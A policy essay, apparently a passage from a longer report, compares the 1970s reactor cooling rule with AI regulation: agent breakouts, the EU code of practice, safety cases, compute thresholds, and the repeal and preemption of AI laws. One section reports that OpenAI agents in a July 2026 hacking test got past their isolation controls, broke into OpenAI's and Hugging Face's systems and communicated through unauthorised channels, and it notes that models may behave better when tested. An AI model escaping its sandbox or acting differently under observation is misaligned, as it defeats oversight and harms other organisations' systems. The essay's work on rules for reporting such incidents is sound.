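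| Cladding that reacts with water or steam | No more than 1% | No more than 1% |
| Shape of the core | Water can still cool it | Water can still cool it |
| Long-term cooling | Required | Required |

The 17% limit corrected the measure by accounting for both how hot the cladding gets and how long it stays hot, since it absorbs more oxygen as either increases. If a tube wall is 0.6 mm thick, no more than about 0.1 mm of it may turn to oxide. The reduced temperature limit also came from experiments on brittleness that participants had discussed at the hearing. The commission could now point to the evidence for each number, which it couldn't do in June 1971, though the changes look small for 22,000 pages of argument.

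The current text, in eCFR's *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, also covers the remaining steps. The company that holds or wants the licence must show compliance by calculating what would happen in a range of accidents, up to a complete break of the largest pipe. If it finds a mistake that changes the peak temperature by more than 50°F, it has 30 days to report it and propose a schedule for fixing it. It reports smaller mistakes once a year. If the calculations don't follow the rule, the regulator can restrict the reactor's operation, which is a much easier threat to use than closure.

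### The 1988 change

The limits apply to calculated values because nobody can deliberately melt a commercial reactor to test whether it complies with the rule. Bad calculations would make the limits worthless, so in 1974 the commission prescribed the calculation method in an appendix, with many deliberately pessimistic assumptions.

By the 1980s the regulator had much better experimental data. An NRC paper on options for revising the rule explained that some required assumptions were unrealistic or more pessimistic than the data justified. One option was to allow realistic calculations but lower the 2,200°F and 17% limits to keep a margin for error. Another was to keep the limits and make each company work out how wrong its calculation might be.

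The NRC kept the limits but allowed companies a second way to show that a reactor meets them. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1988) reviewed the change in May 1988, and the NRC published it that September as *Emergency Core Cooling Systems; Revisions to Acceptance Criteria* (1988). A company may still use the old pessimistic method. To use a realistic one instead, it must compare its model with experiments, estimate the uncertainty, and show a high probability that the reactor would stay within the limits.

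Suppose the limit is 2,200°F and two companies each calculate a peak temperature of 1,900°F. The first can show that its estimate is very unlikely to be more than 200°F too low, so it passes with 100°F to spare. The second has less data and can only show that its estimate is very unlikely to be more than 350°F too low. Its peak could therefore reach 2,250°F, and it fails. It can pass by paying for better experiments that narrow this margin, so the rule gives it a reason to reduce its uncertainty.

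The NRC has received a petition to replace its temperature and oxidation limits with a limit on the share of fuel rods that burst, set at 1% in an accident with a small break and 10% in one with a large break. This measure is closer to what the public cares about, because burst rods release radioactive material. But in July 2026 the rule still contained the 2,200°F and 17% limits.

### Agents that leave their test environment

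The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is a good case for applying the same six steps to AI. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were taking a hacking test with reduced safeguards. They got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face's. A research model that OpenAI used only internally was mainly responsible.

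Officials could write much of a rule about this today.

| Step | What they could write now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | An agent under test acts on systems whose owners never agreed to it | Little |
| Measure | The number of unauthorised actions | An agreed measure of how likely a model is to try |
| Threshold | One unauthorised action | An acceptable rate of attempts |
| Duty | Isolate the test, watch it, stop it and report | Little |
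| Proof of compliance | Logs that agents can't alter, and an outsider's attempt to break the isolation | A way to show that a more capable model couldn't get out |
| Consequence | The test stops until the developer has fixed the fault | In Britain and the United States, a regulator that can order this |

The middle column would make a short rule:

> Before testing an agent, the developer lists every system the agent may use. The list includes another organisation's system only if that organisation has agreed in writing. If an agent gets past a security control, or acts on a system that isn't on the list, the developer stops the test, keeps the logs and tells the regulator within 24 hours of discovering it. The test restarts when the regulator agrees that the developer has fixed the fault.

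Requiring the owner's agreement prevents a developer from listing the whole internet and so never breaking the rule. This is plausible, because AISI deliberately gave agents open internet access in its own test that July. The requirement would be inconvenient when agents need to download ordinary software, so developers would have to keep copies of that software inside the test network.

This rule might have helped well before July. CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a report on the company's technical findings, states that the behaviour behind the break-in had appeared in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments. Under the specimen rule, OpenAI would have had to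 stop the test and bring in the regulator when it discovered the first breakout. But the deadline starts only on discovery, so a developer can avoid reporting by not reading its logs. The rule should therefore also specify who reads the logs and how often.

The regulator should also decide what period an outside investigation covers. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident, but only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their 91 pages of analysis therefore couldn't establish how OpenAI had handled the earlier warnings.

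The gaps in the last column are harder to fill. Officials can count breakouts afterward, but they would rather know beforehand whether a model is likely to attempt one. Suppose a developer runs an agent 300 times in a sealed network and it never tries to get out. The true rate of attempts could still be as high as about 1%, by the same arithmetic as for a model that keeps failing a task. If the developer then runs 1,000 agents, it should be prepared for ten attempts. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 clean runs.

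Even 30,000 clean runs might not be enough. The calculation assumes that runs are independent, but OpenAI's models communicated with each other through unauthorised channels, so one agent's discovery may help the others. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. An agent with a dull task has less reason to break out than one stuck on a hard task, so the rate depends on which tasks the tester picks. A regulator that set a limit of one attempt in 10,000 today would be choosing a number before anyone had agreed on what to measure, as the Atomic Energy Commission did in June 1971.

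### When to use a principle

Until there is an agreed measure, a regulator can state the aim and leave the means to the developer. Lawyers call this kind of requirement a principle, such as "developers keep agents under control during tests." They call a requirement that states exactly what to do a rule, such as "report within 24 hours."

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett et al., 2024) compares rules with principles. Rules give companies more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit a regulator that doesn't yet know which behaviour would make people safer, but they take more work to enforce because someone has to judge each case.

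Schuett and colleagues see a range between the two and think the right point on it varies by requirement. They ask how specific each requirement should be, at most, and whether the legislature, the regulator, a standards body or the developer should fill in the detail. They apply these questions to nine safety practices, including model evaluations, the security of model weights and the reporting of vulnerabilities.

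"From Principles to Rules: A Regulatory Approach for Frontier AI" recommends starting with principles and moving towards rules as knowledge improves. In the meantime, the regulator should closely supervise how developers apply the principles and urgently build up its own expertise. This advice assumes that experts don't understand the risks well, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are in the best position to invent better ones.

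The main weakness of this advice is that it depends on supervision, which is the hardest part to supply. A developer that interprets a principle for itself will rarely decide that it has to delay a product, and an official who disagrees needs to know enough to explain why. Governments with 40 safety staff may have principles and no supervision. That's a reason to turn a principle into a rule as soon as anyone can write a decent one, even if the rest of the subject has to wait. In the agent case, a rule on reporting can be written now, but it's too early for one on the model's tendency to break out.

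A regulator can also keep a general principle after writing numerical criteria. When opponents of nuclear power went to court to shut down or slow 20 plants, they argued that the 1971 criteria conflicted with the general requirement for abundant cooling. The judges disagreed, partly because the requirement and the criteria served the same standard of safety, according to ELR's *Nader v. NRC* (1975). Keeping both is useful when a company meets all the numerical criteria but is still plainly unsafe.

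### From principle to deadline in the EU code

The EU has divided the work much as Schuett and colleagues suggest. The AI Act contains the principles, and a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills in some of the detail. Its safety and security chapter has ten commitments for developers of the most capable models, each with more specific measures. The code is voluntary, and OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. A developer that doesn't sign has to show the AI Office another adequate way of complying with the Act.

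The ninth commitment, on serious incidents, goes furthest towards a rule. Article 55 of the Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a company and a regulator could argue for months about what is undue. Under the code, the developer promises to have people and procedures for finding, recording and reporting such incidents. A measure under that commitment then sets deadlines for the first report, counted from the day the developer learns that its model was involved:

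- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights

The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

These deadlines are easy to check, but they have two weaknesses. The days count only from when the company knew of the incident. OpenAI (2026) published its first account of the July break-in on 21 July, eight days after the end of the period that METR and Redwood examined, yet that wouldn't necessarily have broken a five-day limit. The deadlines also apply only to serious incidents, so an agent that escapes its test network in May and does no damage may never trigger one. The specimen rule would cover that escape, but it would also produce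 many more reports, most of them about trivial faults, and the AI Office would need people to read them.

Other commitments stay much closer to the general principle. Under the fourth, developers decide whether a model's risks are acceptable by comparing them with risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable, but each developer defines its own, so two companies could get similar results from similar models, reach opposite conclusions and both comply with the code. Gardhouse and colleagues worry that giving developers so much discretion, and letting the industry help write standards, could weaken the limits on agents. Their worry seems justified for the tiers, though a common threshold would have required a measure that nobody had in 2025.

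### Where safety cases fit

When a regulator can't prescribe a test, it can ask the company for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Safety cases belong to the fifth step, showing compliance. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people, Britain made operators of offshore platforms write a safety case for each installation.

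The three methods differ in how much the regulator decides. Under the 1974 reactor rule, the regulator set both the limit and the calculation. Since 1988 it has set the limit, but a company may defend its own calculation. With a full safety case, the company also has to argue that the remaining risk is low enough.

For a hacking test, the main claim might be that no agent can affect a system outside the test network. The developer would divide this into smaller claims, for example that the network has no route to the internet, that the agents can't obtain passwords for other systems, and that a monitor would stop them within a minute. Each claim needs evidence, such as a report from a specialist who spent two weeks trying to get out of the network.

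Clymer and colleagues (2024), who adapted safety cases to AI, describe several arguments a developer can make, including that its model isn't capable of the harm, that controls would prevent the harm, and that the model can be trusted even though it is capable. After the July 2026 incident, OpenAI could hardly have argued that the model responsible was incapable. It would have had to rely on controls, and somebody would have had to ask why the previous ones failed.

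The code of practice has a similar provision. Before releasing a model, a developer sends the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and what conditions would invalidate that explanation. Stating those conditions may be the more valuable part. If OpenAI had written in April that its isolation was adequate unless an agent got past a control, the events of May would have ended its permission to continue.

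Safety cases fail when people write them to justify a decision they have already made. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and 14 people died. The official review found that its safety case had missed the main dangers, largely because the people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. A regulator that accepts safety cases therefore needs staff who can challenge them. One way to test a case is to give it to a specialist for a week and ask her which claim she would try to disprove first.

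### How much evidence to require first

Each of these rules burdens companies, so they will ask what evidence justifies it. Bommasani and colleagues (2025), a group of about 20 researchers writing in *Science*, want AI policy to reflect scientific understanding rather than hype. A rule aimed at the wrong danger wastes the time of the few people who could be working on the right one, and it is hard for governments to withdraw. In earlier work on open models, Bommasani also argued for looking at marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people could already do with a search engine or ordinary software. Restricting a model has little benefit when its marginal risk is low.

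In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) describe the harm of waiting for more evidence before regulating. Tobacco and oil companies spent decades calling for more research while the harm continued. AI companies hold most of the evidence and choose what to publish. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others, and there is no data on harms that have never happened. A high standard of proof therefore delays rules and also steers them away from the dangers that are hardest to study.

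The two groups disagree less than this suggests. Bommasani and colleagues also want governments to produce evidence, by encouraging tests before release, requiring companies to disclose more about their safety practices, monitoring harm after release and protecting outside researchers. Casper and colleagues would begin with similar rules. They list 15 aims for policies that help governments learn about risks, and think such policies need less justification than limits on what a company may build. The two groups still disagree, mainly about how much proof those limits should need.

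The reactor case supports waiting for better evidence before acting, but only if somebody is paying to collect it. Critics in 1971 wanted the government to shut all 11 operating plants because of four tests with a nine-inch core. The technical problems later proved solvable, so a shutdown would have been an expensive mistake. But the evidence was thin because the government had not funded enough research. In the late 1960s budget officials asked why the commission needed more money for safety research when it was already licensing reactors as safe. Spending on the safety of ordinary reactors fell from more than $30m a year to about $23m. By early 1971 eight of the 12 researchers supporting the main Idaho programme were about to lose their jobs, and the laboratory had taken the test model apart to build a better one but had no money to put it back together.

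It seems sensible to require more evidence for more burdensome duties. A plausible danger is enough to justify a duty to report, which takes a developer a few hours. One agent escaping its test environment is enough to justify stopping a test for some days. To keep a model off the market for months, a regulator should have results that an independent team has repeated. In 1971 the commission's interim limits reduced some plants' power by a few per cent while experts continued to argue, which was about right given what was known. But the commission was wrong to hide the tests and to announce the limits before its own task force had finished.

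The hardest cases are dangers that would be both new and very large. Suppose agents in a properly sealed network keep trying to get out, but none has succeeded. The developer can truthfully say that nobody has been harmed. A regulator could order the developer to stop training the model behind those agents for 60 days and to pay for tests of whether the attempts are becoming more common. If the tests are reassuring, the order will have delayed training by two months.

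## Keeping rules in force and up to date

A regulator can order a 60-day halt to training only if its legal power still exists when the agents start trying to get out and that power covers the model in question. Politicians can repeal a rule, weaken it or leave it unenforced. A rule can also stay in force while the technology changes, until it covers the wrong models.

Protecting a rule from political interference often makes it harder to keep up to date. If a legislature writes a threshold into a statute, a new government can't remove it without a vote, but the regulator can't correct it without one either. If a minister can change the threshold quickly, she can keep it up to date, but she can also set it so high that the rule covers nobody.

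Several laws decide which models they cover by setting a threshold for the computing power used in training. The threshold in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 was the easiest to update, because the commerce secretary could replace it, but it lasted less than 15 months. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. In California, only the legislature can change the threshold.

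### How the compute threshold aged

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) treats every useful threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what officials can measure. Training compute was a good compromise in 2023 because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and only a few companies could afford the largest amounts. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that regulators could also roughly predict how much better a larger training run would make a model.

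The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) operations. 10,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach that threshold in about a month. They would take nearly ten months to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶.

The European threshold suited the strongest models of 2023. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI's growth, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. Biden's order set its threshold at 10²⁶, which was probably more than any model had used at the time and would have covered the next generation. California used the same threshold in SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier developers.

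By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimated were above 10²⁵ FLOP, and 22 more that might be. It put only two above 10²⁶ FLOP, xAI's Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Both totals are presumably higher now, but there is no reliable current count. Article 52 of the AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but it does not seem to have done so by early December 2026. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above the European threshold by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above California's.

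The European threshold therefore covers many models well behind the frontier. A new model no better than the original GPT-4 could exceed it if its developer trained it inefficiently. The AI Office's roughly 40 safety staff could not examine 200 models closely.

The threshold also misses more and more models that could be dangerous. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out that better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a given ability requires. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the requirement for language models halves roughly every eight months. At that rate, if a dangerous ability takes 10²⁵ operations today, a competitor could reproduce it in two years with an eighth as many and stay far below the threshold. Developers can also pass on some of a large model's ability using little compute, by training a smaller model on its answers.

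A training threshold also leaves out computing power used after training. In AISI's hacking tests, for example, the same models could complete much longer tasks with more tokens. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that neither the European threshold nor Biden's accounted for this.

These faults need opposite corrections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposal to raise the European threshold to 10²⁶ and review it periodically. The AI Office would then no longer have to oversee models that have fallen behind, but it would miss even more of the small models that have become dangerous. A lower threshold would do the reverse. A single threshold can't identify both the most advanced models and the most dangerous ones, so legislators have to decide which they want to find. The AI Act leans towards the most advanced, since it requires the Commission to amend the threshold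 when necessary "to reflect the state of the art".

The Commission has been slow to update the threshold. In February 2026 an internal note listed a review of it among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission hadn't committed to one. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in September.

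### Triggers based on capability or company size

In an early case for compute thresholds, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggested using compute only as an initial filter, which regulators would later refine with other features.

One refinement is to base the trigger on tests of what a model can do, as the NSA's classified hacking threshold under Executive Order 14409 does. This kind of trigger targets the danger directly, so it also covers cheap models that have a dangerous ability. But nobody can test a model before it exists, so the trigger comes too late to cover the start of training. Somebody also has to test every model that might qualify, including those of small companies that can't afford testing. And the result depends on how many tokens the tester allows, so a developer that would prefer not to be covered by the law has a reason to stop the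 test early.

Company size is much easier to check. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, for frontier developers with more than $500m in annual revenue. Revenue appears in company accounts and doesn't depend on how a company trains its models. A revenue threshold also exempts universities. But revenue is a poor guide to danger. A start-up with $2bn from investors and no customers could build a frontier model and avoid those duties. A trigger based on research spending would cover that start-up, although its accountants could then argue about what counts as AI research. Neither trigger would cover five people who adapt a powerful open-weight model for hacking.

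It seems best to use compute or spending to decide who must report to the regulator, and tests to decide who must do more. A developer above the threshold for either would register its model and submit its test results. Heavier duties, such as a delay before release, would apply only if the results were worrying. These rules would still not cover a group of five hackers, and the police would probably have to deal with them.

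### Repeal, veto and postponement

Biden issued Executive Order 14110 without needing a vote, and President Trump revoked it the same way on 20 January 2025. The order had required developers to report on their largest training runs. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a detailed rule requiring quarterly reports, but it hadn't finished the rule when Trump took office. Trump's replacement order called for a plan to strengthen American leadership and remove barriers to AI development, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026). The US AI Safety Institute survived under new names, perhaps because, unlike the reporting duty, it had staff whom the new administration could put to other work.

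Companies can undo self-imposed commitments even more easily. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic revised its safety policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

California's first attempt was SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024. It would have required developers of very large models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He then asked a group of experts for advice, which became the *California Report*, and signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto.

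SB 53 requires developers to publish safety information and report critical incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It doesn't require developers to hire auditors or build a shutdown switch. It kept the 10²⁶ threshold, even though that was the feature closest to Newsom's stated objection, which suggests that the burden on companies mattered more than the threshold. Anthropic publicly supported the new bill. The lighter burden makes the law weaker, but a law that companies can accept has fewer people working to repeal it.

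EU lawmakers have postponed deadlines written into the AI Act itself. Duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) took effect six days before that date and postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The main reason it gives is that technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

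The Commission had asked for the standards in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The first standard came out only in October 2026. Companies could fairly complain about having to meet requirements that nobody had spelled out. But those that had prepared on time gained nothing by doing so, and next time they may wait to see whether the deadline moves.

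The postponement didn't change the duties on general-purpose models (Mondaq, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*). Lawmakers used the same regulation to ban AI systems that make realistic sexual images of people without their consent. Reopening a law can therefore strengthen parts of it, though supporters can't be sure it will when they agree to reopen it.

American state laws face a different threat, because Congress can override them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Trump then tried to curb these laws without Congress. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal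 Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules could displace laws like Colorado's.

Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the act with a milder law based largely on notices, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuits may not have been the main cause, since the governor had doubts about the act from the start. Still, the change gave opponents most of what they would have gained by winning in court.

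In June 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reported on a House proposal to override state AI laws for three years. The resulting bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from placing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, argues that companies need one national standard. He cites online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data they need to do it. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, replied that "three years is a lifetime in AI", according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

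By early December 2026 Congress had passed no such override. On 19 November Lori Trahan, the bill's Democratic sponsor, proposed to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Democrats won both houses in that month's elections, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). These majorities improve her version's chances once the new Congress sits in January, but they are well short of the two-thirds needed to overcome a presidential veto.

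### Why some reforms survive

*Reforms at Risk* (2008), by the political scientist Eric Patashnik, examines what happened to major American reforms after Congress passed them. In 1986 Congress abolished many tax breaks, but the industries that had benefited still had lobbyists and won many new tax breaks over the following years. The airline deregulation of 1978 lasted much better. Congress closed the agency that had controlled fares and routes, and airlines rebuilt their businesses around the new freedom, so there was soon little of the old system left to restore.

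In Patashnik's account, a reform tends to last after it becomes law if it weakens the institutions that supported the old arrangement and leads people to invest in the new one. The reporting duty Biden introduced did neither in its 15 months, so hardly anyone lost money when it ended. A legal requirement for audits would probably be harder to repeal, because auditors would earn their living from it and insurers might come to rely on the reports.

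Those auditors would also object to changing the audits if the regulator found that the audits were measuring the wrong thing. Companies just below a compute threshold would defend it long after it had stopped making sense. People who defend a rule against repeal also tend to resist corrections to it, so a legislature should encourage investment in the duty while keeping the technical details easy to change.

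### Tools for updating rules

| Tool | Who can use it | Usual speed | How someone could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad duty in a statute, with details in secondary rules | A minister or regulator, often subject to a legislative veto | Months | Change the details until the duty covers nobody |
| Scheduled review | A regulator or outside panel | Every one to five years | Hold the review and ignore it |
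| Expiry date | The legislature, by declining to renew | On a fixed date | Block renewal, or demand concessions for it |
| Standard cited by reference | A standards body | Often years | Delay the standard or weaken it in committee |
| Emergency power | A minister or regulator | Hours or days | Renew it repeatedly, or use it against a disliked company |

The EU threshold is an example of a detail in secondary rules. After the Commission drafts a change, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have three months to object, and either can extend the period by three more. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to make these changes. Otherwise, the power lasts until 2029 and then renews every five years unless one of them objects. The EU took nearly eight months to pass the postponement as ordinary legislation, which was quick for such a law. America's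 reactor cooling rule is also secondary, so the regulator could revise it in 1988 without an act of Congress.

Scheduled reviews are cheap, but a fixed schedule is a poor guide to when rules for a fast-changing technology need review. Under SB 53, a state department recommends changes to the law's definitions every year from 2027, which the legislature can ignore. Financial regulators also specify what triggers a review, which is a useful addition. In July 2026, the European Commission adopted a regulation that resets the thresholds above which firms must put certain derivatives trades through a clearing house and sets out what triggers a new review, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *European Commission adopts Delegated Regulation amending RTS on clearing thresholds under EMIR* (2026). For AI, a serious incident involving a model below the regulatory threshold would be a sensible trigger.

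An expiry date forces a legislature to look at a rule again, but it helps the rule's opponents. The American ban on assault weapons ended in 2004 because Congress didn't renew it, and no member had to vote for repeal. Expiry dates suit experiments and emergency measures better than basic duties.

If a legislature cites a specific edition of a technical standard, the rule will become outdated, but if it cites whichever edition is current, a private committee can change what the law requires. A committee can also hold up a law by finishing a standard late, as in the European delay. That delay did not affect the EU's rules for general-purpose models, because the EU relied on a code of practice for them. By October 2026 the Commission had not asked for a standard on such models.

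Emergency powers are for when ordinary rulemaking is too slow. Under a 2004 act, British ministers can make emergency regulations before Parliament has voted. The regulations lapse within seven days of reaching Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers can make new ones. An AI regulator's emergency power needs similar limits. The export order that shut down Anthropic's frontier models was fast, but the company had no obvious way to appeal.

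### A specimen clause

The clause below fixes the duty in statute and lets the threshold move:

> The developer of a covered model must give the regulator its safety test results before anyone outside the company uses the model, and must report a serious incident within 24 hours of discovering it. Only Parliament may change these duties. A model is covered if its training took more operations than the threshold, or if the regulator finds that its dangerous abilities match those of a model already covered. It stays covered until the regulator publishes reasons for releasing it. The threshold is one-tenth of the operations used to train the largest model known to the regulator, which publishes the number every January and reviews it within 60 days if a model below it causes a serious incident. The regulator may set a lower threshold, which takes effect after 30 days unless either House objects.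 A threshold higher than one-tenth needs the approval of both Houses. If the regulator misses a deadline, the existing threshold stays in force.

If the largest known training run took 4 × 10²⁷ operations, the threshold would be 4 × 10²⁶, so a start-up's model trained with 10²⁶ would not be covered automatically. The regulator could still cover it under the second paragraph if it proved as good at hacking as a covered model.

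A moving threshold also keeps the workload predictable. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimates, with wide uncertainty, that a threshold at one-tenth of the largest model would catch about 15 models a year. At the low estimate of 187 person-weeks per model, a testing institute that spent half its time on new models would need about 128 technical staff. A finance ministry can plan for a staff of that size. A fixed threshold would catch more models almost every year, so the number of staff needed would keep rising.

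However, the formula could exempt dangerous models. If one company trained a model ten times larger than any before it, the threshold would rise tenfold the following January, and its competitors' next models might fall below it. The regulator would then have to lower the threshold or bring those models under the rules one at a time. Parliament could limit how much the threshold rises each year, but the institute would then have more models to test.

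The clause also depends on developers' self-reported figures, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that no government has an independent technical way to check them. A company that understated its largest training run would lower the threshold for everyone, including itself. Overstating would be more tempting, because it would raise the threshold and free smaller models from the duties. The regulator should therefore ask for electricity bills and chip records before it accepts a claim of a record-breaking run.
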